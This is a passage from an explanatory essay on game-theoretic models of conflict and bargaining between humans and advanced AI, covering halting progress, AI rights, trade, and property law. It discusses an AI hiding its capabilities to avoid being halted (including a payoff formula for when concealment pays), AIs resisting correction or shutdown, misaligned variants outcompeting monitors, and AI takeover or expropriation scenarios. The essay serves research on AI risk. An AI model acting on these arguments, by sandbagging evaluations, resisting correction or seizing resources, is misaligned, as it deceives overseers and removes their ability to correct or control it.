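Mohseni models this choice. Humans and an AI first reach an agreement. Humans can then halt the transition to more capable and independent AI and keep the current terms, or let it continue and bargain again with a stronger AI. They halt whenever the later agreement would give them less than the current one. Suppose humans now get 60 and the AI gets 40. Further progress would raise the total to 300, but the AI would then be strong enough to leave humans only 50. Humans therefore halt, although both sides would have been better off if progress had continued and humans had received 100 and the AI 200.

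If humans would halt AI at some level of independence, bargaining power and ability to harm them, they would also halt it at any higher level. They are therefore under the most pressure to halt it just before the largest shift in power. Mohseni shows that if the AI could commit in advance to giving humans a share later, humans would never lose a better deal by halting it. A sufficiently aligned AI would also solve the problem, since it would treat humans well without a binding commitment.

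However, companies and countries each make this decision separately. A company that halts may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that halts may fall behind its rivals. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to states and argues that there is a significant risk that one state will attack another before the other can build superintelligence. Such a war could come before one between humans and AIs, since it doesn't require AIs to be misaligned or to fight as a side of their own.

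Halting also depends on knowing how capable an AI is, and an AI that expects to be stopped has a reason to hide its strength. Mohseni works out when hiding pays. If humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, it pays as long as it costs the AI less than

(1 − η) × V

where V is the expected value to the AI of being allowed to continue and η is the chance that tests detect the concealment. If V is 100 and tests catch 30 per cent of concealment, hiding pays at any cost below 70. If they catch 95 per cent, it pays only below 5.

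Under these conditions, every highly capable AI hides its ability in equilibrium, whether or not it is aligned. Catching an AI hiding its ability would therefore not be evidence that it was misaligned. The result requires that highly capable AIs are rare enough that humans don't assume every AI is one, and that capability and alignment are unrelated.

The claim about aligned AIs depends on what alignment means. In Mohseni's model, an aligned AI gives weight to human welfare, and it might hide its ability because it thinks people would gain if it continued. An AI that its developers had successfully trained to be honest would be strongly averse to deceiving them, so it would not meet the model's condition for hiding. Mohseni advises against making a halt depend on capability alone. An AI would have less reason to hide its ability if it could show that it was both capable and safe, and would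 then be allowed to continue.

### Slowing the shift down

Goldstein proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities and limiting how far AIs can improve other AIs. In late 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies made similar proposals.

Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The proposal includes outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

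OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

Amodei's waiting periods would mainly affect the speed of the shift, while OpenAI's limits could also restrict its size. The ten-period examples suggest that both matter, since spreading out the fall prevented war when the fall was to 50 per cent but not when it was to 10 per cent. A slower pace would help with the larger shift only if people used the time to align AIs or find a way to make promises binding.

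Small delays may achieve little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December 2026 that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If every company had to wait 60 to 90 days at each generation, the total delay would be much longer, especially if each model would otherwise start building its successor immediately.

A limit also needs a measure, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. It is an even worse measure of an AI's chance of winning a war. OpenAI's requirement for safeguards is more promising from Mohseni's point of view, because permission to continue would not depend on ability alone.

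Slowing AI development in one country could make war more or less likely, because that country becomes less threatening to its rivals but may come to fear them if they don't slow down too. An agreement to slow down together would avoid this only if each side could check that the others weren't secretly training stronger models. Baliga and Sjöström describe models of hidden arming where a state attacks because it suspects that its rival is about to complete a weapons programme. A secret data centre could arouse the same suspicion.

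### Could the stronger side prove its restraint?

Instead of limiting its growth, a rising side could try to show that it won't abuse its strength. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two difficulties. Penalties that look severe today may be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. And a government that sincerely promises restraint may change its mind, or be replaced, before the promise matters.

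Several familiar ways of building trust work badly under these conditions. Spending a lot of money to show good intentions doesn't set a peaceful country apart, because an aggressive country has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack and would spend the money too. Staking its reputation on a public promise may not reassure others either, because once the country was dominant, it might no longer care what they thought of it.

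Patell and Guest find more promise in arrangements that put something valuable within another party's reach. The United States could keep many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. The United States might try to recapture the chips by force, but it would have to strike the host and its main target at the same time. A more ambitious idea is to build AIs that can't or won't help with such an attack. Rivals would then have to verify that these AIs worked as promised, that their successors would too, and that there were no secret AIs without these limits.

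Reassurance may not need to be perfect. Other countries won't be certain that AI could give anyone such an advantage, that the United States would get it, or that it would use it to destroy them. If they also expect to catch up eventually, a promise that lasts a few years may be enough to keep them from starting a war.

These difficulties would be worse for an AI side, because retraining can change a model's goals far more quickly than an election changes a government's. But the AI side would have one advantage, because developers can inspect and test a model in ways that no government would let a rival use on its leaders. In the two-period example, the AI side needs to guarantee humans only an extra 0.20 in the second period. Chips under human control could provide that guarantee, but only while the AI side couldn't take them back.

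Humans would have to show restraint as well. Baliga and Sjöström note that civil wars are hard to settle because rebels who make peace usually have to disarm, and then cannot enforce the terms. An AI that accepted an off switch would be in the same position.

The timing of such guarantees matters because the rising side gains bargaining power as it grows stronger. Mohseni recommends building commitment devices while humans can still halt AI progress. Humans and AI would have to bargain over the terms of any device, and an AI that no longer needed humans would have little reason to offer them good terms.

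## Would AIs gain more from trade with humans than from conquest?

While AIs still need things that people supply, trade could give them a reason to keep the peace, because they would lose that supply if they destroyed the people who provide it. That would make their promises of peace easier to trust. How well trade would protect people depends on how much they can offer and on whether AIs could get it more easily by force.

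### From a prisoner's dilemma to a market

Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib make the fullest case for peace through trade. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that present law pushes AIs and humans towards war. The law lets a company delete or retrain its AIs, and the company has good reason to do so, since an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. A misaligned AI can foresee this, so threatening to punish it for bad behaviour adds no deterrent, because it already expects to be deleted.

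In the model, an attack is any attempt to permanently disable the other side, so for humans it includes shutting AIs down. The first number in each cell is the AI side's payoff and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

In Salib and Goldstein's model, AIs do better by attacking whether or not humans attack. They get 1,000 instead of 0 if humans attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if humans don't. Humans face the same choice, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on a surprise attack being worth more than peace. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit, and chose this one partly because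 it is the hardest to escape.

A right not to be deleted might not be enough to prevent conflict. Humans would still make AIs work for them but would treat them less harshly, which in the model gives AIs 1,500 for obeying and humans 3,500. AIs would then obey, because rebelling would get them only 1,000. But if a lone attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, AIs would still need more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave humans with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving AIs alone. AIs would also doubt that humans would respect the right for long, because it takes from humans whatever it gives AIs.

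Trade makes both sides better off. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each party gets a payoff of 3 if both keep the bargain and 1 if there is no deal. Without courts, each would do best by cheating, since a successful cheat gets 5 and the victim gets 0, so neither would trade. If courts can make cheats pay damages, both do best by keeping the bargain. To take part, an AI would need the right to make contracts, own what it earned, and sue anyone who damaged it or its property.

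A contract not to go to war would be useless, because the winner would leave no court in which to sue. The peace would depend on ordinary deals that courts can enforce. Each deal is worth only 3, but an attack ends trade for ever, and after 1,667 deals trade has paid 5,001. The game becomes:

| | Humans attack | Humans keep trading |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs keep trading | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

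Neither side now gains by attacking a partner that keeps trading. But neither gains by trading with an attacker, so war is still a possible outcome, as in Goldstein's stag hunt. If trade is worth only 5,001, trading is the better choice only for a side that is at least 99.9 per cent sure the other won't attack. If trade is worth twice as much, a side needs to be only 17 per cent sure. Salib and Goldstein recommend granting the rights before AIs are dangerous, to show that humans intend to trade.

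They leave out impatience, and suggest that including it would generally just require more deals. But if impatience is strong enough, no number of deals would be enough. If each side values the next deal at a fraction δ of the present one, an endless series of deals is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one deal a day, each side would have to value a deal a year from now at 80 per cent or more of a deal today. The prospect that trade will end has the same effect. If there is a 1 per cent chance after each deal that humans will have nothing left to sell, trade is worth only 300 on average.

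The model also sets an attacker's total payoff at 5,000, however long it has been trading. A real AI that attacked after ten years of trade would probably keep much of what it had earned. It would therefore compare the gains from attacking now with the gains from future trade, and past trade would not protect humans from an AI that expects to stop needing them.

Salib and Goldstein exclude AIs that "may simply not need anything from humans" and would run no risk by attacking. They write that if the first AIs considered for rights were that powerful, granting or refusing rights would make no difference: "We are dead either way." They also explain that rights could make things worse, because a moderately powerful AI that humans could have beaten might use its earnings to become so strong that it no longer feared war or gained from trade. They would therefore forbid AIs from buying weapons or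 improving themselves without human oversight, and would not give them a right to copy themselves or a general right to privacy.

They still expect rights to do more good than harm, but only because war is practically certain without rights in their model, so rights cannot make it more likely. Anyone who thinks that AIs without rights might remain under control has more reason to worry about making them rich.

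There is some evidence that trade promotes peace between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and an experiment in which Israelis given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases, each group could expect to keep having something the other wanted.

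### What comparative advantage does and doesn't promise

People could have something to sell even if AIs were better at everything. Suppose an hour's work produces either of the following:

| | Designs | Server repairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 10 |
| Human | 1 | 2 |

The AI is better at both jobs. But it could make ten designs in the time it takes to do one repair, while the human could make only half a design in the time a repair takes them. Suppose the AI gives the human four designs for each repair. A human who does two repairs in an hour gets eight designs instead of making one, a gain of seven. The AI gives up eight designs instead of the 20 it would have lost by doing the repairs itself, a gain of 12.

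If the AI became ten times better at design but no better at repairs, each repair would mean giving up 100 designs, and it would have even more reason to hire someone. This is why Salib and Goldstein think trade could last long after AIs surpass humans at every task. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It might pay people to look after its servers, because using computing power to control repair robots would leave less for the search.

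The argument requires something to be scarce. An AI can copy itself, so it won't run short of time, but it might lack the chips or energy to run the copies. A shortage of chips is relatively safe for people, who don't need AI chips to live. But they do need energy, so an AI short of it would have a strong incentive to "let humans starve in the dark", as Salib and Goldstein put it.

This could happen in the example above. The two repairs a human makes in an hour are worth 20 designs to the AI, so the human can't earn more than that. Suppose the land and energy that support the worker for that hour could instead run machines that make 30 designs. The landowner would earn more by renting the land out for machines, and the worker couldn't afford to live. Comparative advantage would still hold, but it doesn't guarantee that either party will earn enough to survive.

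Salib and Goldstein suggest that a very capable AI might solve an energy shortage, perhaps with fusion reactors, and then be limited by chips. Or it might build more chip factories and then run short of energy. Horses are a discouraging precedent for humans. Mohseni notes that the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. The horses could pull as much as ever, but for most of them the work was no longer worth the cost of their feed and pasture.

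Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee safety either. It shows that trade is better than no trade, but a stronger side can also use force, as slave-owners did to profit from the same differences in skill that make free trade worthwhile. If the AI could force the human to do the repairs, and food and guards used up the equivalent of five designs an hour, it would gain 15 designs instead of the 12 it would gain by trading.

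### How much an AI would have to need people

Mohseni works out how much AIs must depend on humans if trade is to leave people at least as well off as they were before AI. The model divides one unit of resources between humans and an AI that doesn't care about them. Let x be the humans' share, θ the AI's independence from humans, and κ the AI's output per unit of resources when it is fully productive.

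1. Without humans, the AI has all the resources but works at only a fraction θ of its full productivity. It produces κθ.
2. With human help, it produces κ(1 − x). For this, the humans' share must be at least x̄, the amount that keeps human workers, institutions and infrastructure going.
3. The AI gains from the deal only if κ(1 − x) is greater than κθ, which means that x must be less than 1 − θ.
4. Humans gain only if x is greater than x_h, the share that would let them live as well as they did before AI.
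5. Both sides can therefore gain only if θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

The AI's capability, κ, cancels out in the third step because a more capable AI gains more from human help but could also produce more alone. Growing capability therefore ends the trade only if it makes the AI less dependent on human help.

In Mohseni's calculations, human welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources that humans hold and s is how productive those resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans held everything and s was 1, so they are as well off as before whenever sx equals 1. The share they need for this, x_h, is therefore 1/s. If AI makes their resources ten times as productive, they need only 10 per cent of all resources. The table assumes that x̄ is 5 per cent.

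| Productivity of resources in human hands | Share humans need to live as before | Limit on AI independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 67% | 33% |
| 3 times | 33% | 67% |
| 10 times | 10% | 90% |
| 100 times | 1% | 95% |

In the last row, it is the 5 per cent needed to keep humans productive that sets the limit.

Suppose productivity has risen tenfold and the AI is 80 per cent independent, meaning that it would produce 80 per cent of its maximum alone. If it gave humans 15 per cent of the resources in exchange for their work, it would produce 85 per cent of its maximum, and humans would have the equivalent of one and a half times what they had before. If the AI were 95 per cent independent, it would give up at most 5 per cent of the resources, which would leave humans with half what they had before. Human work would still be worth something to the AI, as comparative advantage implies,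 but not enough for humans to maintain their old standard of living.

Even below the limit, humans might not get a good deal. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, and for humans that could be much less than they had before AI. An AI that depended completely on people but held all the bargaining power could offer them only the 5 per cent that kept them working, if refusing would leave them even worse off. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of the model's parameter values. A mutually beneficial share existed in 62 per cent of them, but the parties would agree on such a share in only 37 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

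Humans could also weaken their position by competing with one another. If several countries could maintain an AI's power stations equally well, they would undercut one another until none of them gained from the deal. In the model, this happens however badly the AI needs the power stations. To get more, the suppliers would have to act together, or one of them would have to control something the AI couldn't get elsewhere. In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5 per cent of the population controls what the AI needs, and stays better off than before AI until the AI is about 92 per cent independent. Everyone else needs the AI to care about them much earlier. This assumes that ordinary people have less bargaining power than the elite and would lose more in a conflict. Without those two disadvantages, they wouldn't need the AI to care about them when it was 50 per cent independent.

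Competition among AIs would help people. If several AIs bid for human help, they could raise the humans' share to as much as 1 − θ, but no higher, because no AI would pay more than the help was worth. If AIs were 95 per cent independent of humans (θ = 0.95), humans would get at most 5 per cent.

Mohseni's standard for a good outcome is demanding. People might live in peace on much less than they had before AI, so passing the limit on independence doesn't mean war is about to start. Humans could also get better terms if they could make a conflict damaging for the AI. But a peaceful agreement that is better for both sides than fighting can still leave people worse off than if they had never built the AI.

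### When AIs no longer need people at all

Once an AI is fully independent, every resource it leaves to humans reduces its own output, so trade alone can't give it a reason to leave them anything. It would have to care about them. Mohseni represents this with a weight α, where 0 means that the AI cares only about its own goal and 1 means that it cares only about human welfare. If the AI has all the bargaining power, humans end up better off than before AI only if

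α > κ / (κ + u′)

where u′ is how much humans would gain from slightly more resources at the share that restores their old standard of living. With the welfare formula above, u′ is s/e, or about 0.37 × s.

| AI output per unit of resources, κ | Alignment needed if s stays at 10 | Alignment needed if s rises with κ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.73 |
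| 10,000 | 0.9996 | 0.73 |

The exact values depend on the units used to measure each side's welfare, but the difference between the columns doesn't. In the middle column, which uses Mohseni's premise of insatiable goals, the AI keeps finding more valuable uses for resources while people don't, so only almost perfect alignment protects them. In the last column, resources become more valuable to humans just as quickly, and the alignment required never rises. Mohseni accepts that the premise of insatiable goals could be false. One argument for it is that technology can reduce the land, food and energy people need only up to a point, while an AI with an open-ended goal could use anything it got.

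Matthew Barnett, whose argument Mohseni discusses, objects that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. If it can get everything it wants without taking what people have, people lose nothing when trade ends. Mohseni agrees, but an AI that wanted more land or energy could still hurt people by outbidding them. People may also want to keep the power to correct AIs, and even an AI with modest goals would have some reason to resist that.

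Aligned AIs also have to compete with variants that keep more for themselves and so grow faster. Suppose aligned variants leave 10 per cent of their resources to humans and misaligned ones leave nothing. If monitors catch 30 per cent of the misaligned variants and confiscate half their resources, the average penalty is 15 per cent. That is more than the 10 per cent aligned variants give up, so the misaligned ones don't spread. If monitors catch only 15 per cent, the penalty falls to 7.5 per cent and the misaligned variants take over. If the monitors are themselves aligned AIs, there are fewer of them as misaligned variants spread. Even with the stronger penalty, misaligned variants would then win once they made up more than a third of the population.

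### Would a dominant AI tax people or rob them?

The economist Henry Thompson is more hopeful about AIs that nobody can punish. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), he asks whether a superintelligence would take everything people had if it didn't care about humans, wanted resources and was stronger than any government.

In one model it has rivals. People produce zinc, which the AI wants, and can move some of their production to a rival's territory. If the AI takes everything, it gets S now but only s in each later period, because many producers have left. If it takes less, it gets T in every period and people stay. When it values the next period at a fraction δ of this one, restraint pays if

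δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

For example, if S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI holds back if δ is at least 0.67.

The same formula applies if there is only one superintelligence and people can't leave. Producers who are robbed have less reason to make zinc next year, so a patient AI would tax them instead. Thompson takes this argument from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler who expects to stay in power has a stake in his subjects' output. Thompson expects AIs to be patient because software has no natural lifespan. But an AI that expected a newer model to replace it within months would have little reason to protect next year's zinc production.

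Thompson warns that training AIs to be short-sighted could backfire by encouraging plunder. In Saklakov's model of shutdown, however, a patient AI has the most to gain from taking over, which seems to be a reason to make AIs short-sighted. The two results are compatible, because patience can make an AI both more eager to seize power and gentler with its subjects afterward.

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take what people have. The case draws on Peter Leeson's work on banditry in west central Africa before colonial rule. People respond to the threat by producing only enough to live on, which leaves little worth stealing. An AI that wants more has to pay in advance and collect the goods later. Suppose the goods are worth 80 to the AI on delivery, and it could get 60 now by leaving people alone and looking elsewhere. It will pay in advance if the later delivery is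 worth at least 60 to it now, which is 75 per cent of the goods' full value.

Some of these outcomes are better than extermination only in a narrow sense. The taxed producers get nothing in return. Thompson accepts that his reasoning also applies to slavery, in which the AI would feed, educate and care for people as long as this increased what it could take from them.

All three models require people's future output to be worth something to the AI, and Thompson bases that value on comparative advantage. The next table uses invented figures to show how the choice between taxing people and robbing them changes as that value falls.

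| | Take everything now (S) | Tax each period (T) | Income each period after taking everything (s) | Patience needed for restraint (δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human output is valuable | 100 | 40 | 10 | 0.67 |
| Human output is worth less | 100 | 15 | 10 | 0.94 |
| Human output is worthless, but machines can use the land | 100 | 0 | 20 | No amount is enough |

The last row drops Thompson's assumption that an AI always gets more from taxing people than it would after taking everything. The assumption is reasonable for a ruler who needs subjects, but it fails if machines could use the land better than people do. In that case, a more patient AI has more reason to take everything, because it puts more value on owning the land forever.

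The other two models fail for similar reasons. Moving to a rival's territory doesn't help people if no AI wants what they produce, and threatening to stop producing something worthless wouldn't influence an AI. At best, the AI would ignore them. Thompson argues that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal, and that people might pay it to limit the pollution or other harm it caused. But they could only pay with something the AI wanted, which would again give it a reason to steal.

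### When the United States stopped making treaties

American history offers some evidence of when a stronger side stops buying and starts taking. *Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) compared the numbers of treaties and battles between the United States and American Indian nations. According to a summary by John Tierney of the New York Times, quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War the number of battles rose sharply while treaties ceased. A summary by the International Center for Law & Economics, also titled *Raid or Trade?*, says the mainly peaceful period ended in about 1830.

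Anderson and McChesney attribute much of the change to the standing army that the United States built up during the Mexican War of 1846 to 1848. Until then, settlers who wanted to seize land generally had to do the fighting themselves, perhaps with help from a local militia, so they had good reason to negotiate. Afterwards they could lobby Washington to send troops. Army leaders had reason to agree, because wars justified a large force and helped officers win promotion.

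People may find war cheaper than trade if others pay for most of it. Suppose settlers could buy some land for $30,000 or take it in a war that would cost $50,000. If they have to pay for the war themselves, they will buy the land. If taxpayers cover $45,000, war costs the settlers only $5,000, though it still costs the country more than buying the land would.

The timing fits other explanations too. The Mexican War also moved the western US border to the Pacific, as EBSCO's *Native America-White Relations* points out, and opened the western half of the country to settlement. The discovery of gold in California then drew many migrants across the Plains. Dearborn Public Schools' *Plains Indian Wars* (2018) attributes the hostility of Plains nations to travellers' use of their game, timber and grass. These changes would probably have caused more fighting even without a larger army. The army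 also shrank for a decade after 1867 while the wars continued, so its size alone can't explain the number of battles.

Counts of battles and treaties can also mislead. Wooster, in *Military-Indian Conflict*, puts the army's battles and skirmishes with Indians at more than 1,500 by the end of the nineteenth century, but adds that civilian volunteers and state-authorised units fought an unknown number of others. If the count misses many of those, the early decades may look more peaceful than they were. Congress stopped making treaties with Indian nations in 1871, but the government kept negotiating agreements with them under another name.

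Not every treaty was a voluntary sale. In 1835 a small group of Cherokees signed the Treaty of New Echota without their government's approval, and in 1838 American troops forced most of the nation to move west. Thousands died. The treaty was signed in the period when treaties outnumbered battles, and its enforcement shows that the United States could use soldiers to take land well before the Mexican War.

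The cost of force is still a plausible part of the explanation, and it would matter for AIs too. A company run by AIs that wanted farmland might buy it if it would otherwise have to build its own army to take it. If a state already had a machine army, the company might find it cheaper to lobby the state to seize the land. What the stronger side wanted also mattered in North America. Fur traders needed Indian hunters and so had a reason to keep trading with them, but settlers wanted the land and did better once its owners had gone.

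## Would law and property rights protect humans who are no longer needed?

Many people live well without selling anything. A retired teacher with savings and a paid-off house does no work for anyone, but the law still protects her property from stronger neighbours. Robin Hanson proposed in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that humanity could retire from a machine economy in much the same way.

Hanson had asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they would want, and most preferred weak, short-lived ones that were easy to kill. Experts at a workshop accepted powerful robots but thought it very important to give them the right values. Hanson thought both groups were focusing on the wrong things. He reasoned that someone choosing a country to retire to wants low prices and little crime, and cares much less about how the inhabitants answer surveys about their values. He argued that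 if robots kept the peace with humans under the same law they used among themselves, humans could live on their "retirement income" in a vastly richer world, however strange the robots' aims were.

Hanson's short essay doesn't explain why robots would keep a law that also protected people. Human retirees can vote, many have children who care about them, and younger people expect to grow old themselves. Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* gives a reason that would apply even to AIs that didn't care about humans.

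### The fear of being next

Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have rights as a basis for trade, so their plan depends on AIs wanting something that people can do. Assadi's plan doesn't. He allows for a future in which humans live entirely on rent, dividends and interest, and argues as follows:

1. Many different AIs own property, and none of them can defeat all the others.
2. Each AI expects better models to replace it eventually. It would then depend on its savings, as humans already would.
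3. Suppose some AIs expropriate humans, which means taking their property without consent or fair payment. Every other AI learns that owners who are no longer useful can lose everything.
4. AIs that fear they will be next work and invest less. Even an AI too strong to rob would suffer, because its suppliers and customers would be afraid.
5. Each AI therefore has a selfish reason to leave human property alone, even when taking it would be easy.

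In this argument, property is a convention, like driving on the left, which people follow because everyone else does. Assadi points out that hunter-gatherers generally made successful hunters share their kills, so respect for private wealth is not a human instinct that machines would have to inherit.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an earlier essay responding to Hanson's claim, adds that the threat of punishment helps keep law stable. It argues that most of the powerful have committed to side with the victim in any smaller conflict, so plotters would have to win over a majority in secret, and any recruit might report them.

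A simple calculation gives an idea of how much fear is enough. Let h be humans' share of all wealth. Let q be the added risk that an AI later loses everything because of the precedent, and L the fraction of all wealth that disappears because frightened owners invest less. Assume that AIs could seize human property without a fight and would divide it in proportion to what they already owned. Each AI's wealth would then be multiplied by 1/(1 − h), so the seizure is a bad bet if

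(1 − q) × (1 − L) < 1 − h

If investment doesn't suffer, this simplifies to q > h, which means an AI should leave humans alone whenever its risk of being next is greater than humans' share of the world's wealth.

| Humans' share of wealth | Each AI's gain from taking it | Risk of being next that deters an AI, if L = 0 | The same, if L = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | Above 50% | Above 47% |
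| 10% | 11% | Above 10% | Above 5% |
| 1% | 1% | Above 1% | None needed |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | Above 0.01% | None needed |

Human property would therefore become safer as humans owned a smaller share of all property, because there would be less to steal. But AIs that regarded humans as a special case might see almost no risk to themselves and expect no fall in investment, in which case even a tiny amount of property would be worth taking.

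### Alaska, Russia, India and Tasmania

Assadi asks why the rest of the United States doesn't seize Alaska's property, which he values at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the Constitution and would easily win a war. His main answer is that nobody would feel their own property was safe afterwards. The gain would also be small, at about $3,000 for each American outside Alaska. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, the podcast host Daniel Filan objected that an ordinary American is in much the same position as an Alaskan, whereas a productive AI would have little in common with an idle human. Assadi accepts that the Alaska example is a thought experiment and not evidence.

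Under War Communism, from 1918 to 1921, Russia's Bolsheviks took over industry, seized peasants' crops and banned private trade. Assadi told Filan that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent, and that Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 per cent of their people. The output figures are about right, but historians usually measure the falls from 1913, so they include the effects of a world war, a civil war and a blockade. The Bolsheviks also threatened almost every property owner in the country. Their failure is good evidence that an economy collapses when no property is safe, but AIs might take property from only one group.

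The English monasteries are a closer test, because the monks lived largely on rents and monasteries were easy to distinguish from other landholdings. Between 1536 and 1540 Henry VIII's government closed about 800 religious houses and took their land. The economy didn't collapse, and laymen who bought the land became firm supporters of the change. Other owners had some reason to fear being next, since in 1547 the Crown also took the chantries, which paid priests to pray for the dead. But ordinary landowners kept their estates. Most of the monks received pensions, so they did not lose everything.

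Assadi notes that some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule, and princely states still covered about two-fifths of the subcontinent at independence. The rebellion of 1857 supports his argument better. The East India Company helped provoke it by annexing several states in the 1840s and 1850s, including Jhansi and Awadh, and the British government afterwards promised the remaining princes that it would respect their rights and dignity. However, the British needed those princes to keep order, so we can learn little from their survival about what would happen to people whom nobody needs.

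Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything made sense for the stronger side. He says that the British couldn't negotiate because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. But in the early 1830s George Augustus Robinson, an agent of the colonial government, negotiated with the surviving groups. About 200 people went to a settlement on Flinders Island, where most of them died. In 1846 some of the survivors petitioned Queen Victoria, stating that they had given up their country under an agreement with the governor. They had no way to enforce that agreement. Assadi also writes that the Tasmanians died out, but thousands of their descendants live in Tasmania today.

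### A rule that protects only AIs

AIs could agree to respect one another's property and nobody else's. Human societies have often had rules like this. American law protected slave-owners' property for generations while treating the people they enslaved as property, and few white Americans feared that they would be enslaved too.

The Cherokees' experience is especially awkward for Assadi's argument because they had joined the settlers' economic system. They had adopted settled farming, courts and a written constitution, and in 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. Georgia defied the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson didn't enforce it. Assadi blames the Cherokees' removal on Jackson's racism and the government's inability to keep settlers out, and argues that it was irrational because it taught other Indian nations not to trust American promises.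 It probably did teach them that, but white Americans' property stayed secure and the American economy kept growing.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains that a sharp boundary between humans and robots is dangerous because each attacker can expect everyone on its own side to join in, and so has less reason to fear punishment. The boundary also looks like a natural place for the attacks to stop, which makes the attackers less afraid of being next. The essay recommends blurring the boundary with many kinds of robots and human-robot combinations, and warns against separate laws for humans and robots.

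Assadi replies that AIs might instead notice the distinction between useful and useless owners. The weakest AIs would then expect whatever happened to humans to happen to them later. Filan suggests that some AIs might be too good ever to be replaced. Suppose those AIs did 60 per cent of the work, weaker AIs did 40 per cent and humans did none. Assadi thinks the weaker AIs might respond to an attack on humans by going on strike or demanding higher pay. Filan answers that the stronger AIs could kill the weaker ones too and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi doubts that the stronger AIs would gain much, because the weaker ones could destroy their computers first, and small models might remain the cheapest way to do simple jobs.

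People's treatment of animals is some evidence that the fear of being next is a weak motive. If it were strong, anyone who expected AIs to surpass humans would hesitate to kill pigs, for fear of setting an example. Filan's impression is that people who work on AI risk are more often vegetarian than the general public, but that most of them still eat meat. Assadi points out that pigs don't respect anyone's rights in return, and that AIs will know from the start that better AIs are coming. Both differences matter, but the people Filan describes also expect better minds to arrive, and that expectation has apparently changed few of their diets.

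AIs might also work together so well that they wouldn't need a convention humans could understand. Assadi gives the example of Amazon and a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man couldn't follow Amazon's contracts or software, but Amazon doesn't take his cart. However, a government stronger than Amazon protects the man, whereas AIs might control the police themselves.

### Why the argument needs gradual progress

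A single AI that could defeat everyone else and run an economy alone would have no use for property law. Assadi accepts this, so his argument depends on such an AI being unlikely. He uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which AI systems improve their own software. The outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Each improvement makes the next one come faster if r is above 1, while the process slows to a stop if r is below 1.

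Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that r has exceeded 1 in recent AI research. He expects it to be lower in a sudden burst of progress, because there would be no time to build more chips or collect much new data from the world. He puts the chance of an explosion at 5 to 10 per cent. AI took over a growing share of research at the leading companies during 2026, but we can't tell from this how much faster progress would become with a fixed supply of chips, so his estimate could be right or far too low.

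The long period of cooperation he expects also depends on AIs remaining much better at some tasks than others. In January 2026 he pointed to models that excelled at competitive programming but struggled to book a flight. Agents have improved a lot since then, so he may have overestimated how long office work will need both humans and AIs. His argument is stronger for physical work.

Few companies would pay to build an AI that could leave and keep its wages. Assadi sees this as an advantage, because companies would have to train AIs that wanted to repay them, and so would have a commercial reason to solve alignment. Filan notes that a company able to train such an AI could presumably train it to respect humans anyway. Assadi answers that early AIs may be easy to align, but that their successors' values could drift over many generations, and that property law would protect people once alignment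 had weakened.

### Who would enforce the law?

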